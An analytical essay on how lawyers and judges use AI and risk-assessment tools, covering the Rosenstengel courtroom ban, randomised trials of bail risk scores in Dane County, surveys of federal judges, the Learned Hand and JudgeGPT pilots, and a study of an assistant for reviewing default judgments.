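Today's models are far stronger than o1-preview, but they do not yet complete long legal tasks reliably. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report results from a benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey, in which a task is passed only if the work meets every requirement. The best score rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. One evaluation on the same benchmark found that the best model met about 83% of the individual requirements. These figures are compatible because a model with an independent 83% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all the requirements of an eight-requirement task only 23% of the time. A lawyer would find most of such work usable but would still have to check all of it.

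The time that students saved in trials does not show up clearly in the market for legal services. In 2025, billable hours at 50 of the 100 largest US law firms rose by 0.1%, while revenue across the 100 rose by 13%, partly because rates rose by about 9%. Companies had not moved noticeably more of their legal work to their own staff by 2024, when 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside law firms, compared with 28.7% in 2019. Billable hours grew faster at midsize firms, which charge less, but clients were already moving work to cheaper firms before language models arrived. The US had 8% more lawyers in 2024 than in 2011, when, as Kapoor and colleagues recall, a New York Times headline about document review software read "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software".

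### Reading the answers aloud

Judges have begun to object when a lawyer leaves the judgement to software. In White v. Walmart, a lawyer ran the company's discovery responses through an AI program and sent the court the program's list of deficiencies. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Tim Baker held that this did not meet the lawyer's duty to try to narrow the dispute before involving the court, according to The National Law Review's *Indiana Federal Court Finds You Cannot Rely on AI As a Replacement*. The program could list every possible complaint, but someone still had to decide which were worth pursuing.

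At a hearing in Illinois on November 12, 2026, Tom Applewhite represented Darren Huffman, who had sued his former employer, United States Steel, for allegedly failing to accommodate his disability and retaliating against him. Whenever Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone, sometimes for 20 to 30 seconds, and then largely read from the screen. He often named cases without giving citations, and when the judge asked for one, he asked the AI, according to naTemat's *Sędzia ograła prawnika, który przedawkował AI. Pod wyrokiem zostawiła drobny druczek*. He continued even after she told him to argue the case himself.

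In an order dated November 30, Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI "to address the Court". She saw no sign that he had considered whether the answers were accurate or the arguments served his client, IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports. She found no fabricated citations in his written filings and did not sanction him. Huffman lost the case, but Rosenstengel said that this had nothing to do with the AI.

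Judge Rosenstengel's order bans lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI in her courtroom while presenting an argument or during a trial. She called reliance on AI "fundamentally at odds with the purpose of oral advocacy", according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*. In a footnote addressed to "any AI agent reading this Order", she tells it to remind users who ask for legal analysis during a hearing that courts generally disapprove of the practice.

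Applewhite said he had prepared extensively and used a closed system that drew on a decade of case records. He told Reuters that such technology could help employees challenge companies with far greater resources. That is a serious argument, but it is a stronger case for preparing with software than for reading from it in court. Rosenstengel's ban does not apply to preparation, so a lawyer with few colleagues can still use the software beforehand to find the right pages and test the arguments.

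Lawyers in offices with little money also need tools they can check quickly. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes work with New Jersey's public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. The researchers tried one system that answered legal questions directly and another that searched case law, but neither was accurate enough or easy enough to verify. They settled on a search of the office's past briefs, which the defenders already used and trusted.

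Applewhite's argument is strongest for people who have no lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang found that at least one side represented itself in 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in fiscal 2025. For nearly two decades before that, the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. They think AI has made it cheaper to draft a complaint, but they cite evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. Someone who drafted a complaint with a chatbot may have no other help when a judge asks about it, and in Rosenstengel's courtroom they must now answer without the chatbot.

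## What judges do with risk scores

A risk score affects a defendant only through the judge, who is free to ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions: whether a tool predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

Existing tools predict only moderately well, and judges may predict just as well without them because they see things a tool doesn't, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But judges also respond to things that predict little, including a defendant's demeanour and their own tiredness, so either could be more accurate.

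A tool that is more accurate than a judge may not improve the judge's decisions, because the result depends on when the judge overrides it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the judge alone decides 700 correctly and the tool would get 750 right. Both are right in 600 cases and both are wrong in 150. They disagree in the other 250, where the tool is right in 150 and the judge in 100. The judge would get 700 right by ignoring the tool and 750 by always following it. Choosing the correct side in every disagreement would raise the total to 850, while choosing the wrong side every time would lower it to 600.

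### Judges against an algorithm

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to fill in the missing outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed.

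Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants (the numbers are again invented). The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail, so jailing ten more people prevents four failures. Now suppose the algorithm selects ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, choosing those with the highest predicted risk. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can count how many of those ten failed. If seven did, jailing them would leave 11 failures, three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed.

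By this kind of comparison, following the algorithm could have reduced crime (here, mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

Judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

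These gains come from simulations that assume judges would have followed the algorithm, which was also more complex than the tools most courts use. In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that letting a model decide the cases where judges made such mistakes improved decisions. Whether letting it decide every case would also improve them depends on how bad one considers each kind of error.

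Experiments with laypeople also tend to favour algorithms. An early experiment found laypeople as accurate as a statistical tool at predicting who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better in three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was particularly large when participants did not find out immediately whether each prediction was right. That is closer to a judge's situation, since a missed court date may come weeks after the bail hearing.

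### Dane County: the tool against the judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. Otherwise the judge did not see the PSA.

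In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or time in the area. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit with the court to get out. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

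Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts from which one can calculate how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations:

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
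| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the tool's recommendations can be compared with the judge's own decisions. The tool recommended cash bail for 36.5% of those defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Nobody knows how people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the tool's error rate. The range was narrow enough to show that following the tool would have produced more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. The tool and the judge mostly did not differ significantly in how often they missed people who would fail.

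Whether the judge's decisions or the tool's are better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge's were preferable if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly preferable. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge.

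This finding and the 2018 study's can both be true because the two comparisons measure different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant, which tests how well the algorithm ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested yes-or-no recommendations, which also depend on where people set the threshold. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend cash bail too often. The figure for violence is low partly because only about 5% of the defendants had a new violent arrest, while the tool recommended cash bail for more than a third.

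### Dane County: the judge with the tool

The PSA had a small effect on the judge's decisions, although the judge gave 705 signature bonds in the cases with it and 705 in the cases without it. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen them and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, report 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen.

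The 5.6-percentage-point increase in agreement is the only evidence of influence, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Without the PSA, the judge would have disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases. If seeing the PSA never moved the judge away from the recommendation, it changed the judge's decision in just under one in five of those cases. Some changes were towards cash bail and others were away from it, so the totals hardly changed.

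Did the changes make the decisions better? Nobody can count the judge's false positives directly, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial still reveals how their number changed. Because of the random assignment, both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of them receives either a signature bond or cash bail, so if fewer received a signature bond, more must have received cash bail:

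change in false positives = −(change in people who received a signature bond and behaved)

Imai and colleagues report that 487 of 943 people received a signature bond and came to court when the judge did not have the PSA, compared with 484 of 948 when the judge had it. False positives, meaning people denied a signature bond who would have come to court, therefore rose by roughly half a percentage point with the PSA. The share who received a signature bond and then missed court also rose, by about 0.2 points. The judge's overall error rate was less than one point higher with the PSA, a difference well within chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between the defendants. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests, either overall or by race or gender.

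Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems right for this judge and this tool. But the trial is weak evidence on whether the few changed decisions were good ones. Even if all of them had corrected mistakes, the error rate would have fallen by only about 5.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about seven points, though statistical adjustment would narrow it somewhat. The trial could easily have missed a 5.6-point improvement or deterioration.

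The average may also hide differences between groups. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards higher-risk men. It had no clear effect on racial differences. They stress that the data are preliminary, and only about a fifth of the defendants were women.

### One judge, half the cases

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of a trial can affect how judges respond to a tool. The usual analysis assumes that showing a judge the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. In Dane County, one judge decided all the cases and saw the PSA in half of them. A judge who wants to treat people alike might ignore a tool that is missing from half the cases. Or the judge might learn the tool's patterns and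 apply them in the cases without a score. Either response would make decisions with and without scores more similar, so the tool's effect would look smaller.

Raji and Liu mainly model the first of these habits. In their model, the judge is more willing to give way the more often scores appear:

chance of giving way = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score)

Suppose b is 10% and a is 20%. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases defers to the tool in 20% of disagreements, which is close to the Dane County figure. A judge who sees scores in every case defers in 30%. If judge and tool disagree in 30% of cases, the tool changes 6% of decisions in the trial but would change 9% in a county that used it in every case.

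A trial could also overstate the effect. Judges may have only a limited capacity to act on warnings, so that each new one carries less weight:

chance of giving way = b − a × (share of earlier cases with a high-risk score)

If b is 25%, a is 30%, and a third of all scores are high, the judge defers to the tool in 20% of disagreements during the trial but only 15% once every case has a score. In a third version of the model, judges lose trust in a tool as they see it make mistakes.

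Imai and colleagues checked whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu object that the check shuffled the order of the cases but still left half of them with scores. The check therefore could not detect whether judges respond to how common the scores are.

Raji and Liu's argument rests on theory and simulation, not on a new trial. Using the Dane County data, they simulated several judges and varied how often each one saw scores. For one group of defendants, this changed the estimated effect by up to ten times. But the simulated judges were made to behave according to the model, so the result does not show that real judges do. Raji and Liu recommend trials that also randomise how often each judge sees scores, with some perhaps seeing them in every case and others in none. Such a trial would need many judges, because with only two, a difference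 between the judges could look like an effect of the tool.

The Dane County trial measured the effect of giving one judge the PSA in half of the cases. A county that adopts the tool for every judge and every case might see a larger or smaller effect.

### When judges do respond

Judges have responded more strongly elsewhere. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The effect across all cases would be smaller, since many decisions are not close. The Minneapolis Fed notes that adding recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. A court that wants to inform judges without steering them may therefore prefer to show only the score.

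The same judge can also respond differently to risk scores at different times. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who had to win competitive partisan elections to keep their jobs. Shortly before an election, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards, they returned to their usual release decisions. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often brought little benefit to the public.

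A review of 22 observational studies found that the use of risk tools was associated with less incarceration and less reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small, but the odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which would lower a jailing rate of 30% to about 21%. The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem, since more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, and anyone who simply compared jailing rates before and after would credit the tool with the whole drop.

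### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep more low-risk people out of prison. Judges were explicitly told that the tool was supposed to lower the prison population, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the tool led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though judges often departed from its recommendations. The study detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety.

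In a 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassurance for people who fear that judges will rely too heavily on such tools, but it is less reassuring for a legislature that adopted the tool to change sentencing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would override the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which suggests that some overrides may reflect racial bias.

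Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that judges have aims besides preventing crime. That makes it harder to call an override a mistake in sentencing than in a bail decision, where the law typically requires judges to focus on what the defendant might do before trial. A sentence also punishes a past act. Many risk tools give younger people higher scores, yet a judge can reasonably treat youth as a reason for mercy. The judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is undeserved.

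Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The rise would be larger if judges had good reasons for imprisoning people that the score did not include, because the simulation assumes those people would reoffend as often as released people with the same scores.

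### Which overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examine whether judges have such reasons. They studied bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards and, like Kleinberg and colleagues, relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

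To find out what the more successful judges did differently, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the more successful judges' decisions, which suggests that they used the information systematically. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

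The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group contains about six judges. Still, the finding suggests another reason why the Dane County judge did better than the PSA's recommendations. Judges differ greatly in how well they override, and a trial with one judge may happen to have picked a good one. The finding also suggests that a court should not encourage or discourage all overrides alike. If the better judges succeed because they notice aggravating circumstances, developers could add that information to the tool, provided someone records it reliably before the hearing.

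## What judges do with language models

A risk score gives a judge one number on one question, but a judge can ask a language model for anything, from correcting the grammar of an order to saying who should win. The model's effect on a court therefore depends on what judges ask it to do.

### How many judges use them

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US federal judges from December 2025. The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges then serving in the main trial, appeal and bankruptcy courts, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

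Daniel Linna, who led the research, argued in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample is a good basis for conclusions about all federal judges. The researchers emailed 502 randomly chosen judges, but only 112 responded, and judges with no interest in AI may well have ignored the email. The share of AI users among all 502 would be 14% if none of the other 390 used AI and 91% if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible.

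The answers also depended on the question. When Jaitley and colleagues asked what judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these judges had just said that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Perhaps some don't think of a search in Westlaw as using AI. The 110 judges who answered this question reported these uses, among others:

| Use | Share of judges |
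|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures represent two judges each. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that even judges whom the National Center for State Courts had identified as early adopters benefited most in administrative work, such as drafting speeches.

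Almost 40% of the judges who responded to Jaitley and colleagues said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some didn't know whether their staff used it at all. About a fifth formally prohibited AI in chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy. Policies that prohibit AI and policies that permit it overlap a good deal, because some judges who "prohibit" AI allow research in Westlaw, while some who permit it forbid drafting. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

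### Deciding before the draft or after it

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses AI far more than most judges who answered it. Before a hearing, he gives the parties' filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline that would take a clerk up to an hour, as Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He may also ask it to suggest questions for a lawyer or find weaknesses in a claim. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case. Two state judges whom Wu interviewed, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, also said they decide before they draft.

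Jessner is testing Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges. The Los Angeles County Superior Court gave it to about half a dozen civil judges in a pilot that costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. Learned Hand condenses hundreds of pages of motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class-action settlement. It can also draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision that California judges often issue before a hearing, using samples of the judge's writing to guide the style.

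The court requires judges to "review and edit the draft" before they adopt it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, sees a use for AI in repetitive work but calls using it to generate rulings "problematic". He argues that a proposed result greatly influences judges who have not yet taken a position, even when it comes from a clerk. A judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that the draft becomes a "reference point" even for a judge who rejects it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

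The court's spokesman also compares the software to clerks but draws the opposite conclusion. Judges have long had help with research and drafting, he says, and it has never replaced their independent role. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't address Hochman's objection, because he thinks clerks' drafts influence judges too. A duty to edit doesn't address it either, since a judge can correct every paragraph of a draft without asking whether the other side should have won. Having judges write down a provisional result before they open the draft would address it more directly. Jessner and the others who decide first already do something like this by choice.

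Outsiders can't tell from the rulings how often judges in the pilot change the proposed result, though that figure would be useful evidence. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but no rule requires them to disclose it.

### The JudgeGPT experiment

The largest body of evidence on judges with a language model comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues ran their randomised trial of JudgeGPT, which searches the country's case law before it answers. The 1,559 judges who enrolled make up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups:

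| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The groups differ so much in size because demand was high and the judicial academy that ran the courses wanted more judges in the first one. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course also had six lectures and covered AI's limits and biases, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

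Access alone led to little use. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent an average of just over 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those with generic training, which is roughly the fourfold difference that Mehmood and colleagues report. They also estimate a gap of 212 prompts to 25, but that comparison counts all use since judges were assigned to their groups, and most of the targeted group started five to eleven months earlier. Some of the early gap also came from homework in the targeted course that required the tool, but the gap kept widening long after the course ended.

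The number of people logging in to JudgeGPT each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, about 15% of registered accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer general chatbots. Even in the control group, 55% said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, so the trial partly compares JudgeGPT with other AI tools.

### Did the courts resolve more cases?

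The random assignment gives good support to the findings about use. The findings about court output rest on a weaker comparison, because Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest figures end in December 2024. The control and generic-training groups did not start until February 2025, so they play no part in this analysis. Mehmood and colleagues instead used the 487 judges who received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to this first group, and tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts with a higher share. Their main estimate is:

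extra cases resolved in a year = 9,239 × share of the district's judges in the first group

That share was 20% in the median district, which gives 1,848 extra cases. This is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases the average district resolves in a year.

If only the trained judges, a fifth of all judges, became faster, a 6.3% rise in resolved cases means that each of them resolved about 32% more. That is a large increase for a tool they prompted about five times a week on average. Judges with access did not report longer hours or a heavier workload. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign of higher productivity, but it could also mean that the estimate is too high.

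There are two reasons to suspect this. The researchers randomised judges within the group that volunteered, but a district's share also depends on how many of its judges volunteered, and districts with more volunteers may differ from others. 2024 was also an unusual year, with cases closed across Pakistan rising by half, from 3.3 million in 2023 to 5.0 million. The analysis allows for this by subtracting the same number of cases from every district, but a national rise adds far more cases in a large district than in a small one. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant link between a district's share and its earlier caseload, which is somewhat reassuring on both points.

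A third problem may be an error in the data. A share cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics give the share of trained judges a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The median is 0.2, as expected. If the impossible values also went into the main analysis, a few districts could have largely determined the result. An alternative analysis using the logarithm of the number of trained judges, instead of their share, also finds a positive effect, but a much less precise one.

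Mehmood and colleagues did not name district case counts as an outcome when they registered the trial, because they did not yet have the data. They estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for each dollar spent on it, but this assumes that the apparent rise in output is real and leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the tool. The evidence that JudgeGPT raises output is promising but not conclusive, and figures for 2025 should help to settle the question.

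### Were the decisions right?

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals to other judges within the trial courts. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average, and the rate was less than 1% lower in districts with more trained judges. This is mildly reassuring, but an appeal shows only that someone objected to a ruling. People sometimes appeal correct rulings, and those who lose wrongly may lack the money to appeal. Rulings from the higher courts would be better evidence of whether the cases were decided well, but they may take years.

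Judges also submitted opinions from before and after the course, and a GPT model compared pairs by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% for the control group, a difference that is only marginally significant. Two Pakistani lawyers each read 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. By this test, the model is about as reliable as a lawyer at judging writing.

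Neither the model nor the lawyers saw the evidence in the case. A clear, well-reasoned opinion can still get the facts wrong, or reach the wrong result because it omits a witness. Language models are good at improving clarity and organisation, which are much of what the comparison measured. Someone would have to reread the case files to find out whether the decisions were right.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT

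A language model sorted the prompts in the judges' chat logs by task. Mehmood and colleagues report that, among 805 judges, general legal questions made up 40% of the average judge's conversations, followed by improving text (17%), writing new text (15%) and finding legal sources (12%).

In 8% of conversations, the judge asked how to rule in a particular case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and then asked "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. These requests were concentrated among certain judges, and for half of all the judges they made up less than 1% of conversations.

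The researchers also sorted conversations by how much the judge left to the model. In 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge left a substantial part of the work to the model, asking it to choose the result, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. In another 17%, the judge had already decided and wanted the model only to write or correct the text. Targeted training moved judges towards this second kind of request. It also led them to use the model more to summarise and improve text, and less to answer general legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce false answers.

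Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That seems right for most conversations, though 18% is not negligible in a court. The logs can't show how much the tool influenced the judges, because the classification used only their prompts. A judge who asked about bail may have ignored the reply or asked only to test a view they already held. But the answer to a request for information can sometimes decide a case. One judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. That counts as a general legal question, but if a plaintiff had not appeared, the answer could determine whether the suit went ahead.

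This may also partly explain the contrast with the American survey, in which only 4.5% of judges said they used AI to inform decisions. Judges who think of such a question as research would report it that way rather than as informing a decision.

### An audit of default judgments

A court's decision is easier to check for correctness when the law lists specific requirements. Worledge and colleagues reread the files of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had given a default judgment against someone who never responded. Law students spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. Three of them reviewed each case independently, and the majority decided.

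They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late or no proof that the company owned the debt. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the award. Errors that the company should have corrected first appeared in 32%. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. But the court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so at 4%, up to 1,200 people a year would be ordered to pay when the court should have refused the judgment.

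The court had hardly been filtering requests for default judgment. About half of the cases came from a random sample of these requests. The court refused none of the sampled requests on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects serious enough to require refusal.

### What the Default Assistant changed

Worledge and colleagues then tested the Default Assistant, whose recommendations cite the case file. They trained their 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Besides making review about a quarter faster, the assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points. The gains in accuracy varied by requirement:

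| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

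A gain of 5.3 points can make a larger difference over a whole case, because a reviewer has to get every requirement right. If errors were independent, students alone would judge all seven correctly in about 42% of cases and students with the assistant in about 63%. Errors probably cluster in difficult files, which would raise both figures.

Many of the errors the assistant prevented were false alarms. For defects a company could correct, students working alone wrongly rejected 31% of sound cases, compared with 18% for students with the assistant. The assistant made less difference to the most serious defects, which appeared in 11 of the 204 reviews in each group. Students caught eight of these alone and nine with the assistant. It helped more with excessive claims, where students caught 11 of 18 alone and 17 with it. The court accepts too much, so these catches matter more to defendants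 than the overall accuracy figure, but there are too few of them for a firm conclusion.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes relied on it too much, accepting a wrong recommendation on a requirement that others had judged correctly without the assistant. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, fewer than the errors the assistant helped students avoid. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, which suggests that they were checking its work. On the seventh, comparing the amount requested with the complaint, they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

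### Ten minutes and four minutes

Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each case. Based on the trial's figures, students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement when working alone and 37 seconds with the assistant. For seven requirements, that is nearly six minutes per case alone and a little over four with the assistant. Assisted students worked at close to the court's pace, which is encouraging for a court that can't hire more staff.

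But the students in the trial had no four-minute limit and could take longer over a difficult file. Under such a limit, the assistant could be more useful, because an attorney working without it might never reach the page with the missing date. The limit could also make the assistant more dangerous, since the easiest way to save time is to accept the recommendation without opening the source. The trial can't show which effect would be larger.

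Experience could also increase or reduce the assistant's benefits. Attorneys who have read hundreds of these files may find a payment date almost as quickly without the assistant. They may also recognise a suspicious document that a student would miss. But after months of mostly correct recommendations, they may check less carefully than students who used the assistant for a single session.

Both groups of students also had an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use. Even students without the assistant were much more willing than the court to reject a case, perhaps partly because of the checklist and the extra time. The court could introduce a checklist without buying any software. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which would provide far better evidence if it measured the checklist's effect separately from the assistant's.

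### Checking a requirement or proposing a result

The same Los Angeles court is involved with both the Default Assistant and Learned Hand, but reviewing their output takes different kinds of work. When the Default Assistant reports that a complaint gives the date of the last payment, a reviewer can check the date on the cited page in seconds. Without the tool, the reviewer might have to search the whole file, so it saves time even when its output is reviewed carefully.

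A tentative ruling is harder to check. Suppose an employee claims age discrimination and the employer asks the judge to end the case before trial. The judge has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the employee based on all the evidence. Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, told the Los Angeles Times that its software tests every sentence of a draft against its sources and gives the judge links to them. The judge can use a link to confirm that a manager made a remark about someone's age, but not to determine whether the remark justifies a trial. The draft could also leave out the most important testimony even if every sentence in it is accurate. To find the omission, the judge would have to go through all the evidence, which would take up most of the time the software saved.

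Rodriguez's approach to such a case is somewhere in between. He told Wu that he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He can check the statements it finds, but not those it misses, and he still decides whether the statements are enough.

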